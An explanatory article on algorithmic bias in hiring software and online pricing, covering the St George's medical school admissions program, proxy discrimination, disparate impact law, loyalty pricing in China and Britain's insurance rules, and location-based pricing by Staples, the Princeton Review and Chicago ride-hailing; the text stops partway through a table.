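# Algorithmic bias on online platforms: prices, hiring filters and ad delivery

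## How a program can discriminate without being told to

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer program systematically treats groups of people differently in a way that its stated purpose does not justify. A program that screens applicants for a driving job can justifiably reject people without a licence, because the job requires one. If it also rejects women more often than equally good male drivers, it is biased. On online platforms, the problem arises mostly in software that sets the price a customer sees, scores or ranks job applicants, or chooses which users see an advertisement.

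The law in many countries forbids discrimination by sex, race, age, disability and some other traits, known as protected characteristics, in fields such as employment and housing. A company can break such a law on purpose, and software gives it new ways to hide its intent. But Solon Barocas, then a researcher at Princeton, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst were more worried about unintentional discrimination, which they expected to be "far more common and easier to overlook". They wrote this in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination.

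### Learning from examples

A programmer can write a screening program as a list of rules: so many points for a degree, so many for experience. Machine learning replaces the written rules with examples. The developers collect records of past cases, and each record holds details about a person (degree, years of experience, words in the résumé) together with an outcome, such as whether the firm hired that person. In the simplest version the program then gives everyone a score:

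score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x expresses one detail as a number, and each w is the weight that detail carries. To find the weights during training, the software starts with arbitrary values, compares the resulting scores with the recorded outcomes, adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until the mismatch stops shrinking. The employer then uses the same formula to score new applicants. Modern systems have far more weights and more complicated formulas, but training still means adjusting weights to fit examples.

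A hiring program can learn to take four points off an applicant's score for a degree from a women's college without anyone deciding that it should. If past recruiters marked such graduates down, a negative weight reproduces their choices better than a weight of zero, so training produces a negative weight. The training procedure cannot distinguish a pattern that comes from ability from one that comes from prejudice. As Barocas and Selbst write, the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth".

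Bias can enter such a system from four main sources: the goal the developers choose, the past decisions they use as examples, proxies (permitted data, such as a postcode, that reveal a protected characteristic), and the market or users around the finished product.

### The goal and the examples

An employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first turn "good" into something measurable. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, uses punctuality as an example. Poorer people may live further from the city centre, where the jobs are, and so arrive late more often because of traffic and unreliable trains. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, a program that selects people who are rarely late will put them at a disadvantage, even if they outperform their colleagues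 at everything else. The data may be accurate, but the developers' decision to measure lateness instead of, say, sales creates the disparity. Barocas and Selbst argue that because several definitions of "good" are usually defensible, developers can and should estimate how each would affect protected groups before choosing one.

A program can learn to discriminate from past decisions in two ways. The people who made those decisions may have been prejudiced, as when a manager gave disabled workers poorer reviews for equal work. Or the records may include too few people from some group. Barocas and Selbst imagined a firm with many excellent younger employees and a few excellent older ones who have different credentials. A program trained on that firm's records will mostly learn to look for the younger employees' credentials, and will give a low score to an older applicant with the other, equally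 good background. People usually cite Amazon's résumé-scoring tool as the modern example of bias from past decisions, but a London medical school's program had the same kind of bias some thirty years earlier.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first sorting of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and make the process fairer, since every applicant would face the same evaluation. The first sorting mattered because the school interviewed only about a quarter of its applicants and made offers to roughly 70% of those it interviewed.

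Franglen studied how the human selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until its results matched theirs. He made the adjustments himself, but the aim was the same as in machine learning systems trained on past decisions, which is to reproduce those decisions. By 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 it did all the initial selection (Lowry and Macpherson, *A Blot on the Profession*, British Medical Journal, 1988).

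The national application form did not ask about race, but the school deduced it from surname and place of birth, and the program marked each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". High scores counted against applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could add 15 points and being female added three on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the combined effect in late 1986. In Collier (2020), *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, he describes walking past an office where an administrator was entering applications, and asking him to change two fields for one applicant. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and would get an interview, but scored 37 as a non-white woman, with everything else unchanged, and would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

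Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year, or 3%, may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. (IEEE Spectrum gives the number of applicants as 2,500.) The commission did not serve the formal notice the law allowed. Hansard's *St Georges Medical School* (1988), the parliamentary record of a minister's written answer, dates the commission's report to 25 February 1988 and notes that the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

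Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program added no prejudice of its own and only reproduced the selectors' prejudice, and later writers have repeated the point. They are probably right, but the 90–95% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. IEEE Spectrum reads it as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed. On that reading, they still disagreed on 100 to 200 of 2,000 applicants a year, more than the 60 who may have lost interviews. With that many disagreements, the program could have been somewhat harsher or milder on women and minorities than the panel had been. When Collier confronted Franglen, he replied, "It used to be worse".

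The program made the bias easier to prove than a human selector's prejudice, because anyone at the keyboard could alter one field and see the score change, but few people checked. An administrator who raised the matter internally in 1984 was told it should stay confidential, and a committee that noticed the odd rules accepted Franglen's assurance that their effect was marginal.

### Why deleting the field does not work

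Withholding sex and race from a program may not stop it from discriminating. St George's application form didn't ask about race, but the school's program still penalized applicants by race because their surnames and birthplaces indicated it.

At St George's, working out an applicant's race was a deliberate step, but a learning program can discriminate without one. Suppose past recruiters favoured men and the developers remove the sex field before training. The recorded outcomes still favour men, so any detail that is more common among women helps to predict rejection, and training gives it a negative weight. Weak clues to a person's sex also add up quickly. Take just five of the many details in a résumé or browsing history, each twice as common among women as among men and otherwise unrelated to one another. In a pool with equal numbers of each sex, the odds that someone with one of these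 details is a woman are 2 to 1. For someone with all five, the odds are 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%.

Some developers have gone further and deleted the proxies too. Barocas and Selbst described a company called Evolv, whose software predicted which employees would soon quit. Distance from home to work was one of the best predictors, but Evolv dropped it because where people live in American cities is closely tied to race. Other companies kept using it. It is hard to say who was right, since the measure is predictive and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious". Almost everything about a person correlates a little with race or sex, so removing all of it would leave a program with almost no data on which to base its predictions.

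Proxies can also serve opposite purposes. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* compares a promotion program that ignores sex but marks down people who take more paternity leave with a college that ignores race but uses postcode, high school and parents' income to keep its intake diverse.

Deleting the field also means that nobody can check the results. For this reason, the commission that investigated St George's recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form. Cofone writes in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that a decision-maker must ignore protected characteristics to avoid one kind of discrimination but look at them to avoid another. Cofone proposes altering the training data before the program learns from them.

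### Markets and users

A system can pick up bias after its developers have finished building it. If recruiters on a job site click more often on men's profiles, a ranking that adapts to their clicks will move men up the page. Barocas made the point in lecture slides, *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* (2016), that software that serves the preferences its users have shown can also import their prejudices. In an advertising auction, a difference in the price of reaching women and men can alone skew an ad's audience, even if nobody is prejudiced.

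### Treatment and impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. European law calls these direct and indirect discrimination. The St George's program would be a case of disparate treatment in American law, because changing the sex or race entry changed the score. A program that never receives sex or race but rejects more women through proxies will usually raise a question of disparate impact.

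A disparate-impact employment case has traditionally had three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice produces a significant disparity. The employer may answer that the practice is, in the words of the statute, "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, reduces the matter to one question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, 2026).

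If a hiring model predicts job performance poorly, the employer has little defence. If it predicts well because it has found a proxy for a protected trait, the employer can cite that accuracy as proof that the practice is job-related. The law review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) warned that in such cases Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, "would appear to bless its use", even where the correlation comes from past prejudice.

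The federal government is now challenging the doctrine itself. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office believes the law covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". That reading would exclude most of the cases described in this section, in which nobody intended to discriminate. The opinion does not bind the courts, and Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in October that a disparate impact case was heading to the Supreme Court.

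### The impact ratio

The usual measure of disparity in hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer's software selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 20 of 100 women (20%), the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or about 0.67.

- Men: 60 / 200 = 30%
- Women: 20 / 100 = 20%
- Impact ratio for women: 20% / 30% = 0.67

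The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures include a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 30% is 24%, so this employer would have had to select four more women to reach that rate. A July 2026 analysis in the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November and the change projected to take effect in January 2027.

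The ratio is easy to compute, but people can read too much into it. It takes no account of qualifications, so a low figure needs explaining but does not show the cause. It also ignores the size of the sample. With the numbers above, if the software took no account of sex, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in fifteen, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. With ten times as many applicants and the same ratio, chance could practically be ruled out. The ratio also covers only people who applied, so it can be a perfect 1 even if women never saw the advertisement.

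Detecting discrimination in admissions requires knowing who applied. In the 1980s, 12% of students at St George's Hospital Medical School had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. By that count St George's looked better, even though the Commission for Racial Equality found that it had discriminated. Nobody could calculate selection rates by race for either school, because nobody had recorded the applicants' race.

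### The claim that bias reflects society

People often explain algorithmic bias as existing social inequality that developers' choices and training data pass on to software. Scholars state this idea more cautiously. Barocas and Selbst wrote that an algorithm is "only as good as the data it works with" and may inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers or the wider biases of society, but they did not say that all bias arises this way.

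Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), had already described two other sources of bias. The slogan refers to what they call "preexisting bias", which comes from institutions and attitudes older than the software. "Technical bias" comes from the design, as when a program ranks planes waiting for take-off by the alphabetical order of their airlines. "Emergent bias" appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers planned for.

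Read loosely, the slogan cannot be proved wrong, because people make all software and all markets, so any disparity can be traced back to society somehow. A testable version needs three claims about a particular disparity in a particular system: the same group was already worse off in the past decisions or the population that the system drew on, this inequality entered through the developers' choices or the training data, and changing those choices or data would shrink the disparity. A program that favours women after training on records that favoured men would be evidence against this version. So would an ad that reaches fewer women only because showing ads to women costs more, if neither the developers' choices nor the training data played a part.

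## Higher prices for repeat customers

Online sellers can usually tell whether a visitor has bought from them before, and some charge returning customers more than new ones. Economists call it behavior-based pricing when a seller sets a customer's price based on that customer's past purchases. Hotel sites, delivery apps and insurers have all been accused of charging returning customers more. This practice is hard to square with the claim that algorithmic bias reflects society, because discrimination law doesn't protect loyal customers as a group, and they may not be disadvantaged in any other way.

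### Why loyalty can raise the price

When someone pays $50 for a subscription, the seller learns that they value it at $50 or more. Someone who saw the price and left probably values it at less. A regular customer may also not bother to compare prices. *The Price is Right Mysterious*, an article from Caltech, calls such a person a "poor searcher". Many new customers, by contrast, already buy from a competitor and will switch only for a discount.

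Suppose a seller with no costs offers a monthly subscription for two months to 100 potential customers, who value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $50. Half the people buy, and it takes in $2,500 a month, or $5,000 in total.

Suppose the seller now has software that recognizes returning customers in the second month. If customers don't expect this, the seller's best opening price is about $57, at which 43 people buy. In the second month it charges those 43 people $57 again and offers everyone else a price of about $29, which about 29 people accept. Revenue rises to $5,714. Returning customers pay twice as much as newcomers, and $7 a month more than they would if everyone paid the same.

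Customers who do see it coming will hold back in the first month so that they still count as new in the second. The seller now does best by cutting its opening price to $30, and the 40 people who value the subscription at $60 or more buy. The dividing line is $60 because someone with that valuation gains $30 whether they buy at once or wait. In the second month the seller charges those 40 people $60 and everyone else $30. All 40 buy again, and so do 30 new customers at the lower price. Revenue is $1,200 + $2,400 + $900 = $4,500, less than the seller earned without the software.

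| | One price for all | Recognition, customers unaware | Recognition, customers foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | $50 | $57 | $30 |
| Second month, returning customers | $50 | $57 | $60 |
| Second month, new customers | $50 | $29 | $30 |
| Seller's revenue | $5,000 | $5,714 | $4,500 |
| Buyers' total gain | $2,500 | $2,245 | $3,250 |

The buyers' gain is what each purchase was worth to the buyer minus what the buyer paid, added up over both months.

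The last column is consistent with most of the economic theory. In *Transparency of Behavior-Based Pricing*, Li, Li and Wang (2020) review two decades of models in which customers can observe the practice. The practice lowers profits in most of these models. A monopolist earns less because customers delay their purchases, which economists call the ratchet effect, and competing firms earn less because they use discounts to poach each other's customers. The exceptions include models in which people's preferences change over time.

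Firms do it anyway, and Li and colleagues attribute this to secrecy. Suppose the software is cheap and customers cannot see whether a firm has it. In the second month, the firm gains by using the software, even if it promised not to. Customers expect this and hold back from buying in the first month, so the firm ends up with $4,500.

If the software costs more, a firm can win customers' trust with a low opening price. Suppose the software costs $400, the firm opens at $40, and 60 people buy. The firm could secretly discriminate in the second month and sell to 20 more people at $20 each, but the extra $400 would only cover the software. Customers can work out that the firm would gain nothing by this, so they don't hold back from buying in the first month. The firm takes in $2,400 in the first month and $2,500 in the second, when it charges everyone $50.

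Disclosure laws can therefore leave buyers worse off. A firm that must reveal whether it uses such software can prove that it doesn't, so it no longer needs the low opening price. In the example, it returns to a price of $50 and earns $5,000. The buyers' gain falls to $2,500, from $3,250 when the software is free or $3,050 when it costs $400. Li and colleagues conclude that mandatory disclosure "could hurt consumers".

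This result depends on customers working out in advance how a firm will use their purchases. Disclosure would help the unaware customers in the middle column. Once they knew about the practice, the seller would do better to drop it, and the customers' gain would rise from $2,245 to $2,500. Real customers are probably a mixture of the two types. Some Chinese shoppers clear their cookies or use an app less to avoid being identified as repeat customers, but few people can put off a hotel booking for that reason.

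### Amazon's DVD test

In September 2000, people comparing notes online found that Amazon was charging them different prices for the same DVDs, with gaps of nearly $4 on some titles. Amazon (2000) said it had tested discounts of 20% to 40% on 68 titles for five days and assigned them at random. It refunded an average of $3.10 to 6,896 customers, about $21,000 altogether.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said the company had never tested prices based on demographics. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Sorry We Did It, Glad We Were Caught* (2000), he added that the company did not use its customer database to set prices. He also acknowledged that Amazon had run an earlier test in April and had not planned to tell customers about the tests.

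People still cite the episode as an early example of loyal customers paying more. *Ctrip Accepts Its Fine, but the Algorithm Still Sets Your Price*, a 2026 post on the Chinese blog Tingfeng Yima, repeats a well-known version in which a DVD of *Titus* cost existing customers $26.24 and new ones $22.74. The suspicion dates from the time of the test. ABC News' *Amazon Error May End 'Dynamic Pricing'* (2000) mentions allegations, which Amazon denied, that prices depended on where customers lived and how much they had bought. In the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon Pays a Price for Marketing Test*, University of Michigan researcher Don Harter said he had seen prices vary at least a month before the September test.

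These accounts don't establish why the prices varied. Someone who checks a price on two computers will sometimes see two different prices in a random test too. Finding a penalty for loyalty would have required comparing average prices for many old and new customers, and the accounts contain no such comparison. Amazon said the test was random, which would mean it was not biased against any group. The company had an obvious interest in that explanation, but the only evidence anyone has produced against it is anecdotal.

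### "Big data killing the familiar"

In 2018 the same complaint spread through Chinese social media under the name *dashuju shashu*, "big data killing the familiar", where "the familiar" means regular customers. The phrase made a list of the year's ten most popular new terms, according to Stella Chen's *Big Data Swindling*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary. In December 2020 a blogger accused Meituan, a large delivery platform, of charging existing customers higher delivery fees than new ones. In April 2021 Meituan and nine other companies signed a pledge in Guangzhou not to treat consumers differently.

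Booking sites have an innocent explanation for many price gaps. One site told Xinmin Evening News (2024) that it sells rooms from its own stock and from several agents, each with different costs, and shows the cheapest offer first. When the cheap rooms sell out, the next person sees a higher price, even if only seconds have passed. The newspaper also reported that a room's price varies with promotions and the customer's membership tier. Unlike sold-out stock, membership tier may well be related to customer loyalty.

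### The Trip.com judgment

In the best-known Chinese case, a customer surnamed Hu sued the travel site Trip.com (Ctrip in China), where she held "Diamond" membership, one of the higher tiers. In July 2020 she had paid 2,889 yuan through the app for a lake-view room at a Hilton hotel. When she checked out of the hotel, she learned that its own rate was 1,377.63 yuan, less than half as much. A district court in Shaoxing ruled for her in July 2021.

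The court found fraud. Caixin's *Trip.com Loses Lawsuit Over Undisclosed Third-Party Bookings* (2022) reports that Trip.com had not told Hu that a third-party agent was selling the room, and that the company lost its appeal. It puts the award at 6,045.48 yuan, a refund of the price difference plus three times that amount in damages, though other reports give a total of nearly 4,800 yuan. The district court also held that the app collected more personal data than it needed. It ordered the company either to let Hu use the app without accepting its privacy policy or to stop the unnecessary collection, according to Qu's *Trip.com ordered to make exception to privacy policy in lawsuit* (2021).

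Qu describes the ruling as a finding of price discrimination. But the reported grounds do not include a finding that an algorithm raised Hu's price because she was a loyal customer. The court compared her price with the hotel's rate. To make a finding about loyalty, it would have needed to compare her price with what a new customer would have seen in the app at the same moment. If the agent's markup applied to everybody, a first-time user would have paid 2,889 yuan too.

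In *From Consumer Rights to Personal Information Protection*, legal scholars Wen and Zhu (2025) cite the appeal judgment as an example of how Chinese courts handle such claims. They write that judges usually ask whether the price was reasonable, and treat one "far above the market price" as fraud without examining how the seller set it.

Later accounts often leave this out. The OECD's *Ctrip Penalized for AI-Driven Price Discrimination Against Loyal Customer* (2021), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says the app used big data analytics to overcharge Hu. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) says people often cite the ruling as the first in China to recognize price discrimination based on big data.

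### Surveys and field tests

To isolate the effect of loyalty, a researcher would need to compare prices for many pairs of accounts that differ only in purchase history, checking each pair at the same moment, on the same kind of phone and without coupons. The Chinese evidence mostly falls well short of this.

Surveys measure only how many people believe they have been charged more as repeat customers. In 2018, 51% of 2,008 people told the newspaper China Youth Daily that they had been victims of this practice. A year later, 57% of more than 3,000 respondents told the Beijing Consumers Association the same, and 88% thought the practice very common. Trip.com and Fliggy, two of the companies under suspicion, denied it, according to TechNode's (2019) report on the association's survey. By 2022, the share in Beijing who believed they had been victims was above 80%.

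Respondents also mean different things by the term. In one of the association's surveys, 61% said it mainly took the form of different discounts for different users, 46% cited prices that rise after repeated viewing, and only 37% cited different prices for different users at the same time. A price that rises between two visits does not show that users are charged differently, because it may have risen for everyone.

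The best-known field study comes from Sun Jinyun's team at Fudan University. In 2020 more than 20 MBA students took rides in Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen, Chengdu and Chongqing, using Didi, Meituan and other services. They collected 836 samples, according to Fudan University School of Management's *Is Ride-hailing Apps really the Better Idea?*. iPhone users received an average of 2.07 yuan in discounts on Didi, compared with 4.12 yuan for other users. KrASIA's *Researchers took over 800 trips using Chinese ride-hailing apps* adds that the apps were more likely to recommend roomier cars to iPhone users.

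This is better evidence than a survey, because the team recorded actual rides. But it compares riders by phone and doesn't separate old customers from new ones. Didi could have given iPhone users smaller discounts because an expensive phone suggests that its owner has money, or because of some other difference between the two groups, without considering how often anyone had used the app.

In a January 2024 test for *Hotel Booking by App Runs into Big Data Price Discrimination* (2024), a Chongqing Evening News reporter used two accounts on a travel app to look up the same type of room at a resort in Sanya for the same dates. The gold member's price was 2,910 yuan a night, about 8% more than the ordinary member's 2,699. Neither account used a coupon, and the test removes most of the effect of timing, but it covers only one pair of accounts.

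The platform's explanation is more informative than the test. Customer service said the displayed price includes a discount for newly registered users. So the company accepted that new users could pay less and objected only to how the difference was described, though a discount for new customers can create the same price gap as a surcharge for existing ones.

Comparing prices for the same item may also miss the main effect, because users who are shown different products have no common price to compare. Guo Ru, a product manager at a large Chinese internet company, told Sixth Tone that platforms mostly steer users toward products that match what they seem willing to pay, and seldom change the price itself. The economist Shen Yan noticed that ride-hailing apps always matched her with more expensive cars than her parents got (*'Milking Frequent Users'*, Peking University, 2021). This evidence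 is only one insider's opinion and one person's experience.

### What Chinese law requires

China has legislated on the subject repeatedly. Under Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law, in force since January 2019, a seller that tailors search results to a consumer's interests or habits must also offer options that ignore personal characteristics. The article does not directly forbid charging that consumer a higher price.

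The Personal Information Protection Law followed in November 2021. Under article 24, a company that uses personal data to make automated decisions must ensure that the decisions are transparent and fair, and must not apply "unreasonable differential treatment" to individuals in prices or other terms. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, repeat the ban for algorithms that use a consumer's preferences or transaction habits.

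Scholars disagree about the word "unreasonable". Some think it covers only very large price gaps. Wen and Zhu object that most gaps amount to a few yuan, so under this reading the article would forbid almost nothing. They would look at the reason for the gap instead. They consider a price based on a personal profile always unreasonable, but accept a discount to attract new users for a reasonable period. That exception is sensible, but it leaves platforms with much the same defence that the travel app used in 2024.

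Consumers rarely win in court, according to Wen and Zhu. Platforms argue that prices adjust dynamically or follow the market, and judges have accepted this. In one case, a court in Changsha held that delivery fees for orders placed at different times were not comparable. Wen and Zhu propose that a consumer have to prove only that a price gap exists and that the platform collected personal data. The platform would then have to justify the gap. This seems fair, since only the platform can see how it set the price.

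In January 2026, regulators announced the newest national rules, which took effect in February and bar platforms from using data profiles to charge users different prices. Guo expects open price gaps to disappear because anyone can document them with screenshots, but thinks platforms may instead give new users larger coupons than existing users.

Guangdong province went further on penalties. Its regulation, in force since 1 October, allows fines of up to ten times the illegal gains, as Wu (2026) reports in *Guangdong: "Big Data Killing the Familiar" Can Cost Ten Times the Illegal Gains*. The regulation covers sellers that use algorithms to set different prices on equal terms "without the consumer's knowledge". Under that wording, a seller could apparently charge regular customers more if it told them. To that extent the regulation is a disclosure rule, and whether it helps consumers depends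 partly on whether they resemble the foresighted buyers in Li and colleagues' model.

There has been little visible enforcement against loyalty pricing. In July 2026 the national market regulator imposed a penalty of 5.18 billion yuan on Trip.com over its treatment of hotels, though some commentators presented it as punishment for overcharging regular customers. Slaughter and May's *A costly trip* (2026) explains that Trip.com had abused its dominant position by demanding exclusivity from hotels and requiring price parity, which limits a hotel's freedom to sell more cheaply elsewhere.

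Three days after the penalty, Shanghai's consumer council called on Trip.com to rebuild its pricing algorithm. According to Tingfeng Yima, the company's list of 19 reforms mentioned algorithms only in a general phrase about using them for good. Earlier that month, the regulator had reviewed its main competition and platform cases for the first half of the year. *The Market Regulator's Half-Year Report* (Chen Lin, 2026) lists large fines over unlicensed food sellers and action against a freight platform that used algorithms to push down drivers' pay, but no case about charging loyal customers more.

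### Britain's ban in insurance

Britain has much better evidence, because its financial regulator could obtain prices from insurers. The consumer charity Citizens Advice filed a formal complaint about the "loyalty penalty", and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then studied home and car insurance. It found that many insurers attracted customers with a low first price and raised it at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. Most firms used complex techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch and took this into account when setting prices. About six million people were paying too much, according to interim findings reported in Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*. Together they could have saved £1.2 billion a year by paying the average premium for their risk.

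Since 1 January 2022, a British insurer may not quote a renewing customer more than it would charge an equivalent new one. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, assessed the results for the FCA:

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home insurance | Existing customers paid £95.38 more than new ones | Existing customers paid £49.17 more |
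| Car insurance | New customers paid £20.76 more than existing ones | New customers paid £109.19 more |

Existing car insurance customers are, on average, much less likely to claim than new ones, so they should pay less. Before the ban, price walking had almost cancelled that difference in price. The FCA therefore counts the wider gap between new and existing customers' prices as a success, although it looks like a new penalty on newcomers. It also investigated firms whose figures still suggested that prices rose with tenure, and mostly found technical errors or legitimate explanations.

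A smaller gap doesn't mean customers as a whole pay less. In home insurance, prices for existing customers stayed roughly stable while prices for new ones rose. This resembles leveling down, in which the better-off group loses and the other gains nothing. But inflation was high in these years, so existing customers may have gained in real terms from stable prices.

Chan and colleagues estimated what prices would have been without the ban, to separate its effect from inflation and other changes. They estimated that the ban made car insurance £6.63 cheaper per policy, which would save customers about £1.6 billion over ten years (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

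Insurers can also respond by selling less cover. Chan and colleagues found that average claims payouts were stable and that core policies had not lost features, but they reached no firm conclusion on quality. Fairer Finance, a consumer research company, is more critical. It points to research cited in the evaluation showing that the number of basic "essentials" policies had tripled, and thinks the FCA has played down its part in the increase.

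### Are loyal customers a disadvantaged group?

Loyalty, unlike race or sex, is not a protected characteristic, and American law generally allows a seller to charge regular customers more. Li and colleagues describe a 1996 case in which a Manhattan shopper sued Victoria's Secret for mailing catalogs that listed identical items at different prices. The court dismissed the claim because offering special savings to reward repeat customers or attract new ones was an accepted business practice.

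The Chinese cases don't involve an obviously disadvantaged group either. Hu was a high-tier member staying in a 2,889-yuan room. The gold member in the 2024 test was looking at a resort, and the Didi riders with smaller discounts owned iPhones. If these people paid more because of who they were, it was probably because they seemed able to afford it.

In Britain, it is less clear whether the higher prices fell mainly on vulnerable customers. The FCA describes the loyal customers who paid more as "often vulnerable" in its press release *Premium hikes driven by claims costs*, and its market study found that people with high premiums were less likely to understand insurance products. But its interim report found that all types of customers were affected.

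Commercial incentive is enough to explain the basic pattern. The seller in the two-month example knows only whether each customer has bought before. It has no prejudiced records to learn from, yet it charges loyal customers twice as much as new ones. Sellers may not gain much from knowing which social group a customer belongs to. Tingfeng Yima cites an estimate by the economist Benjamin Shiller that Netflix could raise its profits by 0.3% by personalizing prices using traditional demographic data, and by 14.55% using web browsing histories.

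Social disadvantage can still affect who pays more. British insurers looked for customers who were unlikely to switch insurers, and some people don't switch because they are ill or find insurance hard to understand. An insurer that raises prices for everyone who stays will charge those people more, even if it only meant to profit from customers' inertia.

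## Personalized prices that differ by neighborhood and group

A customer's address can affect a price as much as their purchase history. In the United States, addresses also correlate with income and race, so a company that varies its prices by location can end up charging some groups more without using data on either. Some companies use personal data to set the price that a particular person sees. Critics call this surveillance pricing, while companies and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, usually call it personalized pricing. In the best-known American cases, though, prices varied between whole neighborhoods.

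### Staples and the distance to a rival

In 2012 the office supplies chain Staples showed some visitors to its website a price of $15.79 for a Swingline stapler and others $14.29. To find out why, Valentino-DeVries, Singer-Vine and Soltani simulated visits from each of the more than 42,000 US ZIP codes for their Wall Street Journal article, *Websites Vary Prices, Deals Based on Users' Information* (2012), checking the stapler's price 20 times per ZIP code. They also checked more than 1,000 products in ten ZIP codes and found that about a third varied in price, by around 8% on average.

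Distance from a competitor's store alone seemed to explain over 90% of the pattern in Staples' prices. ZIP codes more than 20 miles from an OfficeMax or Office Depot store got the higher price 67% of the time, compared with 12% for those nearer to one. Staples apparently charged less where customers could easily shop elsewhere, but the areas that mostly saw the higher price also had lower average incomes, about $48,700 compared with $59,900 in areas that mostly saw the discount.

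A rule based only on distance can produce such a gap. Suppose 80% of people in richer areas live within 20 miles of a rival store, but only 50% of people in poorer areas do. With the Journal's percentages, people in richer areas would see the higher price 23% of the time and people in poorer areas 40% of the time:

- Richer areas: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 67% = 23%
- Poorer areas: 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 67% = 40%

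The simulated visits are strong evidence that the price depended on location, but weaker evidence of why, because the reporters inferred the rule from the pattern and never saw Staples' formula. Staples said its prices varied with costs such as rent and labor, and the tests could not rule out that costs played some part. The tests also didn't show what people of different incomes paid. Rural areas tend to have lower incomes and fewer shops, so the price gap between richer and poorer areas may have largely been a gap between urban and rural areas.

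Even so, the case fits fairly well with the claim that bias reflects society. Poorer areas already had fewer competing shops nearby, and Staples apparently chose a rule that turned this disadvantage into higher prices. A single national price would have removed the price gap.

### The Princeton Review's prices by ZIP code

The Princeton Review, a test preparation company, asked customers for their ZIP code before quoting a price for online tutoring for the SAT, a college admissions test. For *The Tiger Mom Tax* (2015), Angwin, Mattu and Larson of the news organization ProPublica looked up the price of one package across US ZIP codes and found that it ranged from $6,600 to $8,400. They reported that Asians were 1.8 times as likely as other people to get a higher price.

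Customers in high-income areas were also more likely to get a higher price, but income did not fully explain the prices. Customers in one ZIP code in the Flushing neighborhood of New York City got the highest price, even though the median household income there was only $41,884. About 70% of residents in that ZIP code were Asian.

The company said it set prices by region, based on its costs and the competition in each market. It pointed out that any group concentrated in places like New York, such as journalists or people who work in finance, would also be more likely to pay more. This explanation is plausible. If 36% of Asian Americans and 20% of other Americans lived in the high-priced regions, Asian Americans would be 1.8 times as likely to get a high price even if the company had never looked at race.

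ProPublica's data could not rule out this explanation or show whether the company had considered demographics when it drew its regions. Comparing ZIP codes with many and few Asian residents inside the same metropolitan area would help test it. If their prices were the same, region would be the better explanation. The data also did not show how many Asian families bought the tutoring or what they paid.

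This case fits the claim less well than Staples does. Asian Americans have a higher average income than Americans as a whole, so it is hard to describe the pattern as software passing on an existing economic disadvantage. Residents of Flushing still faced a high price on modest incomes. They would probably have had no legal remedy, because disparate-impact law mostly covers areas such as jobs and housing, not the price of tutoring.

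### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips, and the city publishes the records without riders' names. Pandey and Caliskan analyzed about 100 million of these records in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (2021). They matched the places where trips began and ended to census data and compared fares per mile across neighborhoods.

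Fares were higher in neighborhoods with more non-white residents, more poverty, younger residents and more educated residents. The study measures each gap with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values:

| Neighborhoods with higher fares | Cohen's d | Chance that a random fare there is the higher of the two |
|---|---|---|
| More non-white residents | 0.32 | 59% |
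| More residents in poverty | 0.28 | 58% |
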